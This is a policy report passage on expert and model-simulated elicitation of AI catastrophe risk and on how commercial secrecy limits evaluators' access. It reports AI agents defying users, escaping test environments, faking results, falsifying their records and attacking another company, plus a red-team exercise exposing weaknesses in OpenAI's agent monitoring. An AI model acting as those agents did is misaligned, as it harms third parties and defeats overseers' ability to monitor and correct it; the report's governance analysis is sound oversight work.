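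### The MIT Delphi

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe a three-round Delphi study that a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran between September and November 2025. The 272 participants, from 37 countries, rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards against AI ("business as usual") and once assuming that they would add practical, cost-effective ones.

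The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Experts claiming the subject | Average chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
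| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, a power failure across several countries, or a worldwide loss of privacy. They acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent. Hurricane Katrina, which cost more than $100 billion in 2005, would qualify. In rating weapons and cyberattacks, one expert may have had in mind a costly computer worm and another an engineered plague. The averages therefore don't give the probability of a million deaths, which a minister worried about catastrophic risk would most want to know.

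The intervals in the table show how uncertain the average is, not how much the experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues report that most experts expected substantial harm but differed sharply on how likely the catastrophic level was.

The count of 18 is also uncertain. The interval for false information starts below 10 per cent, so a similar group of experts might have left that risk off the list. The paper calls 10 per cent a descriptive reference level and warns that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's web page, nevertheless leads with the count of 18 and adds that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The frameworks that the paper cites for this claim come from American dam-safety agencies, which can check their estimates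 against records of dam failures.

The 18 figures also can't be combined into an overall probability of catastrophe. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 per cent. If the same events lay behind all of them, it could be little more than 21.5 per cent, the figure for the likeliest risk. The researchers didn't ask for this overall probability and warn readers not to infer one. The categories overlap heavily. For example, an AI-assisted bioweapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers, would cause harm mostly through other risks on the list.

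The researchers invited 826 people by email or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 or so participants came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three research contributions. Only nine said they worked for a frontier developer, and 79 per cent of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to accept such an invitation, as the paper acknowledges. Of all the participants, 214 finished all three rounds. If sceptics were more likely to drop out, the final averages are too high. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but according to the paper, the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

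The answers are also already dated. One participant supposed in a comment that by 2030 the best models might do engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours. Within months, a researcher at METR predicted a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026.

### The 2022 tournament and its successor

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. It brought together 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years.

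| Event by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.4% |

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The institute then ran a smaller exercise in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics read and debated for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Learning whether the most useful of these events had happened would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

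Studies can produce very different estimates just because they define catastrophe differently. According to Saeri and colleagues, earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. Their own highest figure is at least 60 times as large, but it covers events that would kill nobody.

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this about a 2 per cent chance by 2025, and the AI experts about 9 per cent. When the institute scored the resolved questions on all subjects, neither group was clearly more accurate. The best forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the rest. A government therefore cannot use the forecasters' accuracy so far to settle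 the dispute over long-run risk.

The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly questions a few hundred experts and compares their answers with those of superforecasters. Many of the questions concern the next few years, so the institute can check some forecasts while the panel is still running. It has concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert underestimates progress.

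This is evidence against the suspicion that people who study AI habitually exaggerate its pace. It doesn't prove that they underestimate the danger, because better AI can also help defenders, and test scores don't measure how many people want to misuse a model. But members of an advisory body who have repeatedly underestimated AI capabilities should raise the upper end of their range for any risk that depends on those capabilities.

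### Building a risk from its parts

Quantitative risk modellers break a harm into parts and ask specialists about each one. Murray and colleagues define a risk as how often a harmful sequence of events starts, multiplied by the probability that it runs to completion and by the resulting harm. They first estimate each quantity for a world without AI, then estimate how much AI would change it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed application of elicitation to AI risk. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. To connect these models to what AI can do, the researchers used tasks from hacking tests. An expert assumed that a given task was the hardest an AI system could solve and estimated a range for how much such a system would help an attacker.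 A computer then drew many random combinations of values from these ranges to produce a range for the total risk.

For seven of the nine attacks modelled, the estimated total risk was higher when attackers used the AI systems of the time. But the nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the researchers had language models play the part of experts, and one specialist checked for implausible values. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

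The human experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. They also varied more as the tasks became harder, so the experts disagreed most about the most capable AI, which matters most for catastrophic risk.

A small invented example shows how uncertainty builds up. Suppose experts are 90 per cent sure of each of these ranges.

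| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups trying the attack | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Attempts per group each year | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $50 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Expected damage per year | $12.5 million | $200 million | $3.2 billion |

Each quantity is uncertain by only a factor of two either way, but the bottom row runs from $12.5 million to $3.2 billion, a 256-fold range. If the four quantities vary independently, they are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. If each uncertainty also follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 per cent range for the total is a factor of 2^√4, or 4, either way. This range is $50 million to $800 million, or 16-fold.

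Much of the apparent precision therefore depends on the assumption of independence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop with 22 experts, describes that assumption as rarely justified, although most current models make it. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. An attack with five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, has about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding if the steps are independent, but a 50 per cent chance if one underlying ability decides every step. Experts could also estimate how the quantities are connected, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five quantities to 45 for ten.

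The workshop report also notes that any set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong, so many of these models may give lower bounds on the risk. A high lower bound can justify action, but a low one doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. If the estimated damage from nine kinds of cyberattack already exceeds what a government will tolerate, it can act without an estimate for a tenth. If the total is below that limit, adding the tenth could still push it over.

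Cybersecurity is the easiest case because it has a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods and a long record of real attacks, while loss of control has neither. Jackson and colleagues say that even the record of cyberattacks is becoming less useful, because attackers now use AI in ways that investigators cannot see, making it harder to tell how much damage they would have done without it.

### Language models in place of experts

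Human experts are scarce and slow, so researchers have tried simulating them. In 2026, Lorenz and Fritz proposed "Scalable Delphi", a version of the Delphi study that uses language models to simulate the experts. Each simulated expert has a different description, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer.

The main test used published scores of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks. Lorenz and Fritz held back one score at a time, and five simulated experts predicted it from the others. For the two leading models they tried, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points when the prediction was just the average of the remaining scores. The correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98.

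This is impressive, but estimating the chance of a catastrophe is a different task. The missing score usually lay within the range of scores that the simulated experts could see, whereas an estimate of an unprecedented disaster always has to go beyond the known range. On one of the three sets, the errors were largest when the missing agent had done better than every agent the simulated experts had been shown. When the researchers also hid the names of the agents and the tests, the correlation turned negative on two of the three sets, so the models had relied on information about which systems they were assessing.

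Lorenz and Fritz also compared the simulated experts with people. In an earlier study, two groups of cybersecurity specialists had estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help would succeed in developing malicious software. Estimates from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, differed from the first group's by 5 points on average, but the two human groups differed by nearly 17 points. They cannot both be right, so a close match with one of them is poor evidence of accuracy.

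Language models learn from what people have written, so they may repeat specialists' mistakes along with their knowledge. In a study of melting ice sheets, however, the models' median estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human experts' median. Nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth, so the disagreement doesn't prove the models wrong.

A simulated panel also has less variety than its list of members suggests. In a test on ransomware, first estimates from different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, and by 0.5 points after discussion. When different models played the same character, the estimates differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 after discussion. Five characters on one model are therefore closer to a single adviser than to a panel. Anyone using the method should run it on models from several companies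 and report the first-round answers, before discussion narrows the differences.

The cyber-risk comparison is more worrying. Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts predicted a lower total risk than human experts did, and that the gap widened as the hacking tasks became harder. The simulated experts were also more certain, especially about highly capable AI. An advisory body that replaced people with models to save time could therefore get lower and more confident estimates where the danger is greatest.

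Jackson and colleagues also object to what they call circularity, in which the systems making the estimates have the same basic design as the systems they assess. A capable model might bias its answers if it recognises that they will affect how governments regulate AI. There is no evidence that this happened in these studies, but such bias would be hard to detect because there is no correct answer to compare with the estimate.

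Simulated experts are better for finding weak points in a study than for supplying its conclusions. For example, an analyst can remove a piece of evidence and see which estimates change.

### What the objections do to the numbers

Nobody can write a seed question about past AI catastrophes, which is a basic problem for all these studies. The MIT study did not test its experts' calibration at all.

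The usual proposal is to test forecasters on nearer events, such as how many AI agents will escape from test environments in the next six months. A panel should do this, but the 2022 tournament gives little reason to expect that it would settle the dispute over extinction risk, because accuracy on short-range questions did not correlate with any particular view of that risk.

Jackson and colleagues suggest checking individual steps in a risk model by experiment. Researchers could give some novice hackers an AI model and others only ordinary tools, then compare the difference in their success with the experts' prediction. This would test one step, but researchers would still have to guess how willing people are to carry out a real attack.

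Another objection is that the experts are largely the same people, reading the same papers. Many of those who wrote the MIT paper also took part in the study as experts. The author list includes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës, the chair and vice-chair of the EU's scientific panel, as well as Malcolm Murray, who led the cyber-risk models, and Krystal Jackson, who wrote the workshop report with Murray and others. This overlap is not improper, because the field is small. But if the EU panel cited the MIT figures to support its own view, it might partly be citing its own chair and vice-chair.

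Organisers can reduce selection bias by deliberately recruiting sceptics, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for its eight-week debate. Enlarging the sample without this step would narrow the confidence intervals but leave the bias in place.

The wording of a question can change an answer more than evidence does. In their ransomware test, Lorenz and Fritz asked how much victims would pay if they paid a ransom at all. The briefing said that 30 per cent of victims paid, and that those victims paid $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, when they should have started from $550,000. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 per cent of the human experts' median.

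People's answers also depend on how a question is asked. In surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public put the chance of human extinction this century at a few per cent when asked for a percentage. When the institute asked for odds of "1 in" some number and listed the odds of other rare events alongside, the median answer fell below one in a million. Experts are more used to small probabilities, but they may be affected too. An organiser could give each half of a panel a different version of the main question and publish both results. If the answers differed by a factor of ten, readers would know not to take either literally.

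The objection of false precision is the easiest to meet. A figure of 21.5 per cent implies that the experts could distinguish it from 22.5 per cent, which they almost certainly could not. Reporting the result as "roughly one in five, with wide disagreement" conveys everything the study can support. For estimates built from a long chain of steps, even the order of magnitude may be uncertain.

Defenders of elicitation often say that the numbers are more useful for ranking risks than for measuring them. An error that inflates every estimate equally would leave the order unchanged. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models might give different estimates of yearly damage but the same answer about which safeguard would prevent most of it.

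Ranking risks by expert ratings works when the same people rate every risk. In the MIT study, 34 people who claimed expertise in environmental harm rated that risk, and a different group of 84 rated weapons and cyberattacks. If specialists tend to think their own subject is the most dangerous, and some kinds of specialist do so more than others, the ranking will be wrong. The top five risks were also nearly tied, with average severities between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. When all 272 participants chose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it had come twentieth by severity. The ranking can separate the top of the list from the bottom, but the order within the top group means little.

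Most of these objections don't apply to using elicitation to find out where experts disagree, because that doesn't require anyone to be right. In an ordinary discussion, two advisers who differ a hundredfold on the chance of a serious cyberattack might simply agree that the risk is "significant". A model can show where their difference comes from. If nearly all of it comes from their estimates of the number of capable attackers, an intelligence agency may be able to help. If it comes from whether they expect future AI systems to deceive their developers, the panel knows which experiments to ask for.

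### What an advisory body could publish

An advisory body that runs such an exercise could responsibly publish:

- the exact questions, including what counted as a catastrophe and which safeguards the experts were to assume;
- how many people it invited, how many answered and finished, and who employs and funds them;
- every expert's first and last estimate for each overall question, without names, so that readers can see whether opinion forms one group or two;
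- the results of any calibration test, or a plain statement that there was none;
- any part that language models played, with their estimates kept separate from people's;
- an assumption register for the premises that affect the result most.

The MIT team has already put its data online. Its study shows why the panel should choose its own headline, because journalists will otherwise choose one. A fair summary of one result might read: "In autumn 2025, 84 people who work on AI risk and claimed knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks put the chance of a catastrophe involving either by September 2030 at about one in five on average, if nobody added safeguards. A loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, even without deaths. Their estimates varied widely, and nobody had tested how well they forecast." This summary is less dramatic than a count of 18 risks, but a minister could repeat it without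 misleading anyone.

The panel should not publish a single probability of AI catastrophe, or a total of separate risks. It should also keep such estimates out of rules with a fixed threshold, such as a ban on releasing any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Under such a rule, developers and regulators would argue about whether the true figure was 0.9 or 1.1 per cent, a difference no existing method can detect. Estimates that are wrong by a factor of three can still help a government choose between paying for better monitoring of AI agents and paying for screening of synthetic DNA orders, provided the panel has assessed both in the same way.

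## What commercial secrecy keeps from advisers and the public

A government needs to know how often current monitoring of AI agents fails before it pays for better monitoring. Developers run the tests that measure this, keep the results and decide who else may see them. They have good reasons for some of this secrecy, and advisers do not need everything that developers withhold.

### What developers withhold, and why

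| Material | Good reason to withhold it | What a risk assessor would use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | A thief could run the model without safeguards | Testing the model, which doesn't require owning a copy |
| Training methods and design | Rivals could copy years of research | Explaining why a model misbehaves and whether the next one will |
| Internal test results | They may reveal unreleased products or spoil the test for later models | Judging dangerous abilities and the failure rate of safeguards |
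| Incident logs | They may contain customers' data, unfixed flaws, or reasoning that rivals could train on | Finding out what happened and how close it came to serious harm |
| Plans | Rivals and investors could exploit release dates or orders for chips | Preparing for abilities that do not exist yet |

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights, which assessors have the least need to hold. They need to query the model, including a version with the safeguards off, and the company can arrange that on its own computers. Test results and incident logs matter far more to assessors than weights do, and a company can often remove sensitive details that have no bearing on the assessment, such as a customer's name in a log of how an agent escaped.

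A panel that wants to know whether deceptive behaviour will recur has to find out what the company rewarded the model for doing in training, which may be among the company's most valuable secrets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data. METR had by then documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying their users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results.

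### When a safety finding is a trade secret

American and EU law define a trade secret in much the same way, as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A recipe for training a model clearly meets this definition.

The condition about value causes most of the difficulty with safety findings. Suppose a company learns that its agents reached the open internet during a test. It might lose customers if the news got out, but a rival could hardly make money from knowing it. American federal law requires that someone else could profit from the information, so the claim to secrecy looks weak. The preamble to the EU's trade secrets directive is more favourable to companies, because it counts information as valuable if disclosure would harm the owner's business or financial interests, as disclosing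 a bad test result might well do.

A company has a stronger case for keeping a finding secret when it includes know-how. If a company spent $50 million discovering that a certain kind of safety training teaches models to hide their mistakes, a rival who heard about it could skip the experiment. A panel could often disclose the risk without the know-how by publishing how often the model hid its mistakes but not naming the training method.

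The law sometimes allows even real trade secrets to be published. The US Toxic Substances Control Act generally doesn't keep health and safety studies of chemicals confidential, although it protects manufacturing processes that the studies would reveal. In 1984, in a case brought by the pesticide maker Monsanto, the Supreme Court ruled that the government may have to compensate a company for disclosing its trade secrets, but not if the company submitted the data knowing that the law allowed disclosure. Congress could write a similar rule for AI test results, if it did so before companies submitted them.

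Companies seldom have to argue that information is a trade secret, because a contract can define confidential information as broadly as the parties like. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. An evaluator who signed such a contract might be unable to publish even a finding that no court would call a trade secret.

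### Evidence that advisers never see

Advisers without access to unreleased information have to rely on what developers release, as the UN panel did for many of its claims about capabilities. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel does not explain how it corrects for this evidence coming from developers. They think a panel's independence depends partly on whose evidence it admits and how it accounts for the source.

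This criticism applies more to a company's internal tests than to benchmarks of its released models. Outsiders can rerun those benchmarks, so they would soon discover an inflated score. But they can't check which internal tests the company chose to omit, and a selection of accurate results can still mislead.

Suppose a safeguard fails on average once in every 20 attempts, and the developer runs ten tests of 30 attempts each. Each test has about a 21 per cent chance of producing no failures, so about two of the ten should have none. If the company published only those two, a panel would see 60 attempts without a failure. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the panel could then wrongly rule out the true failure rate of one in 20.

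A panel could reduce this problem by asking for a dated list of every test the company ran, even if most of the results stayed confidential. For the same reason, medical regulators make companies register many drug trials before the trials start. A rival could learn something about the company's worries from the list, but much less than from the results.

Evaluators invited by a company may also see too little. They often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their tests less rigorous, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). If an evaluator finds no danger after a few days with a restricted version, that is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do in six months.

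### Evidence that investigators may not publish

The other barrier is company control over publication. In METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, the researchers saw a great deal, but OpenAI controlled what they could print. METR agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. Two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits, because OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

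For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, they received a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. The extra time and data changed their account. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, meant a stage of a project, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually referring to one that had given hundreds of assignments to the others.

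They never ran the model that did most of the work. OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers could not use it either. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for more data and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

The agreement limited them to seven questions, the last added at OpenAI's request. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they cooperated, and whether the hacking test had encouraged them. The agreement excluded the questions that someone estimating the chance of a more serious incident would most want answered: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how good OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were.

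OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

METR did keep the right to tell readers whether OpenAI had removed something important without acknowledgement. It states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the text mentions. This assurance is useful for the answers in the report, but it doesn't cover questions that nobody was allowed to ask.

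In a footnote, METR also admits that it knew a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing. It stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this pressure. Better rules on redaction would not remove it, because METR would still need companies to invite it back.

Some commenters on the online forum LessWrong judged *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* more harshly. One argued that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could edit it and refuse access next time. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of legal right of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes. The criticism goes a little too far, since the report describes hundreds of agents attacking another company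 and learning to falsify their own records, which a company determined to hide bad news would hardly have allowed to be published. But OpenAI chose the dates, had to agree to the questions and could redact the report, and the next company could apply the same terms more restrictively.

The terms were already better than METR's original ones. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an early statement of METR's position, asks people not to describe the group's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. Non-disclosure agreements covered that work, and METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found.

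### What the law requires

Under Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act, including the scientific panel, must protect confidential information such as trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. The exceptions in EU trade secrets law still apply, including one for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public.

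The article also preserves the power of the Commission and member states to issue warnings, but that provision does not mention the panel. A panel member who found something alarming in a company's file could urge the AI Office to warn the public, but would take a legal risk by issuing a warning alone.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, gives the regulator much more information than the public. Signatories give the AI Office their full safety framework and a full report on each model, with redactions only where national security law requires them. They publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summaries may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the developers' safeguards. The code also calls for "appropriate" access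 for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what this means in practice.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law neither appoints anyone to check the reasons nor requires an outside audit. Reports of serious incidents go to the state's emergency office and are exempt from public-records requests.

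New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and allows redactions on similar grounds. It does not require audits either.

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the auditor assesses whether a company is following its own safety framework, so a company that had never promised to monitor agents during internal tests could pass without monitoring them. Under the draft federal bill that the article discusses, licensed auditors would also judge whether a company's measures are adequate against catastrophic risks. In exchange, the bill would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Transformer thought the federal bill was unlikely to pass.

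### The White House Accord's auditors

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers in the voluntary accord of September 2026. A company controls and monitors its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings. The committee must make sure the problems are fixed. The findings therefore reach the company's directors, but government advisers and the public depend on the directors to pass them on.

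The accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it also does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, ask it to check only a few of them, and still keep the same promise as a company that commissioned a thorough review. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but she is right that these definitions are missing.

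According to MeriTalk, Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force suggested in October that auditors could report to boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for internal controls, so the first auditors may start work without a common standard. The independent committee due to meet by the end of January could be the outside reader that the accord lacks, provided it receives the auditors' full reports rather than summaries written by the companies.

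### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed embedding evaluators inside AI developers with access comparable to an employee's, so that they could watch training and talk to staff. He wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised such evaluators "editorial independence".

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, the consultancy Accenture's specialist AI business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 people signed a letter calling for fully independent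 reviews, broad access and protection from retaliation.

The negotiations were harder than the announcements had suggested. According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

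On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
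| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions. These terms are much better than those OpenAI gave in August. However, SecureBio's review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic can still block publication on one of the subjects that matter most to catastrophic risk.

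UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's daily access, but bank examiners can legally demand documents, and American law keeps most of their findings secret. METR, by contrast, has no legal right of access but can publish much of what it learns.

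METR has continued its work at both companies. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, published on 20 October and 5 November. The second review included METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, which would surely interest a rival. On 22 October, METR also published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one of Redwood's attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

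### Testing the companies' objections

Developers fear that evaluators will be easier to steal from than they are. This justifies controlling copies of confidential material, but is a poor reason to refuse access. From early May 2026, METR (2026) faced a sustained attack by hackers who seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. Other attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models. METR believes that neither group reached sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with the most sensitive material restricted to small groups. A company can reduce the risk further by keeping the evidence on its own premises and machines, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

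The companies also worry that evaluators will take what they learn to a competitor. According to Reuters, the precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That bar is reasonable for individuals but would do harm if it covered whole organisations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, and such comparisons need an organisation that can work with all four. Company observers are a worse idea, because staff are unlikely to criticise their employer in front of a colleague who may report back, and METR has asked for private interviews.

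The third worry is that bad headlines may make companies less candid, with fewer outsiders invited in and staff writing less down. METR's footnote shows that the prospect of losing invitations already influences evaluators. But after the embarrassing August report, OpenAI still allowed the attack on its monitoring system and the publication of the system's weaknesses. OpenAI was under heavy public pressure at the time, so this is only mild evidence that a company can stay candid after embarrassing findings are published.

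The fear that staff will write less down applies mainly to emails and memos. Agents generate their logs automatically, and a developer needs those logs to find its own faults. Aviation offers a partial solution for human staff. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a NASA-run system, while crash investigators use legal powers to collect physical evidence.

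### Remedies

Only a statutory right to information can get evidence from a company that refuses to cooperate. The EU has such a right through the AI Office, which could have obtained the logs of the July attack without an invitation. However, a right to see evidence does not by itself make that evidence public. An international panel cannot give itself this right, so the UN panel would have to ask governments to share what they obtain.

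Standard access contracts could come sooner. They would let investigators set the questions, interview staff in private and publish after a fixed period for the company's comments, with a short list of permitted redactions. Evaluators would no longer each have to bargain alone with a company that can choose someone more agreeable. Developers could refuse to sign, but a government could buy AI services only from companies that had signed.

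Secure reading rooms suit the most valuable secrets. American courts already use them in patent cases, where experts for one company inspect another's source code on a computer with no internet connection and may print only a few pages. An adviser could study a training method in the same way and report whether it was likely to encourage deception. Incident logs are harder to inspect this way because there is too much to read. Many of METR's 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the researchers had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, for most of the analysis. A reading room for AI logs would need a lot of computing power and, preferably, a model from another company.

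Requiring a company to justify each redaction takes little effort, and California already has a version of this rule. The requirement works best when an outsider has seen the full text. METR (2026) received the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its review assessed, among other things, the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages that the public could not. Since 1973, American courts have similarly required federal agencies to list the documents they withhold from a requester and give a specific reason for each. "Intellectual property", the reason METR gives for several of OpenAI's redactions, would be too vague for such a list.

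If the evaluator and the company still disagree, readers can't tell who is right, because neither may reveal the passage. An independent referee could read it and decide within days. CAISSI, the American testing centre, has the technical staff for this, but they have been asked to report informally to the White House, which would make its rulings easy to distrust. A retired judge with a technical adviser might be more credible, if someone other than the companies appointed them.

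The referee would also need a rule for genuine secrets that are dangerous to keep, like the one in the law on the National Transportation Safety Board. The board normally protects trade secrets it learns in an investigation, but it may publish them to protect health and safety. It must first notify the company and, unless delay would be dangerous, give it a chance to object. Congress made the board fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that the officials responsible for aviation would not also decide what the public learned about aviation failures.

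## Classified and hazardous findings, and how to publish around them

Officials in charge of AI policy may be able to classify a finding that embarrasses them, whereas transport officials cannot stop the National Transportation Safety Board from publishing one. AI officials may also have good reason to keep a finding secret, because it would expose an intelligence source or show any reader how to kill large numbers of people. These reasons call for different precautions.

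### Two reasons for secrecy

A government classifies information when it decides that disclosure would damage national security, and officials can later remove that legal status. Hazardous information is dangerous whoever holds it. For example, a method of making a virus more contagious is equally useful to a terrorist whether he finds it in a student's notebook or steals it from a ministry. A finding about AI can be classified, hazardous, both or neither.

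| | Classified | Not classified |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | A government laboratory's record of how a model got its testers past a difficult step in making a weapon | A prompt, found by a student, that makes a public model give the same help |
| **Not hazardous** | The fact that an intelligence agency has obtained a foreign developer's test results | The share of agents that tried to leave a test environment |

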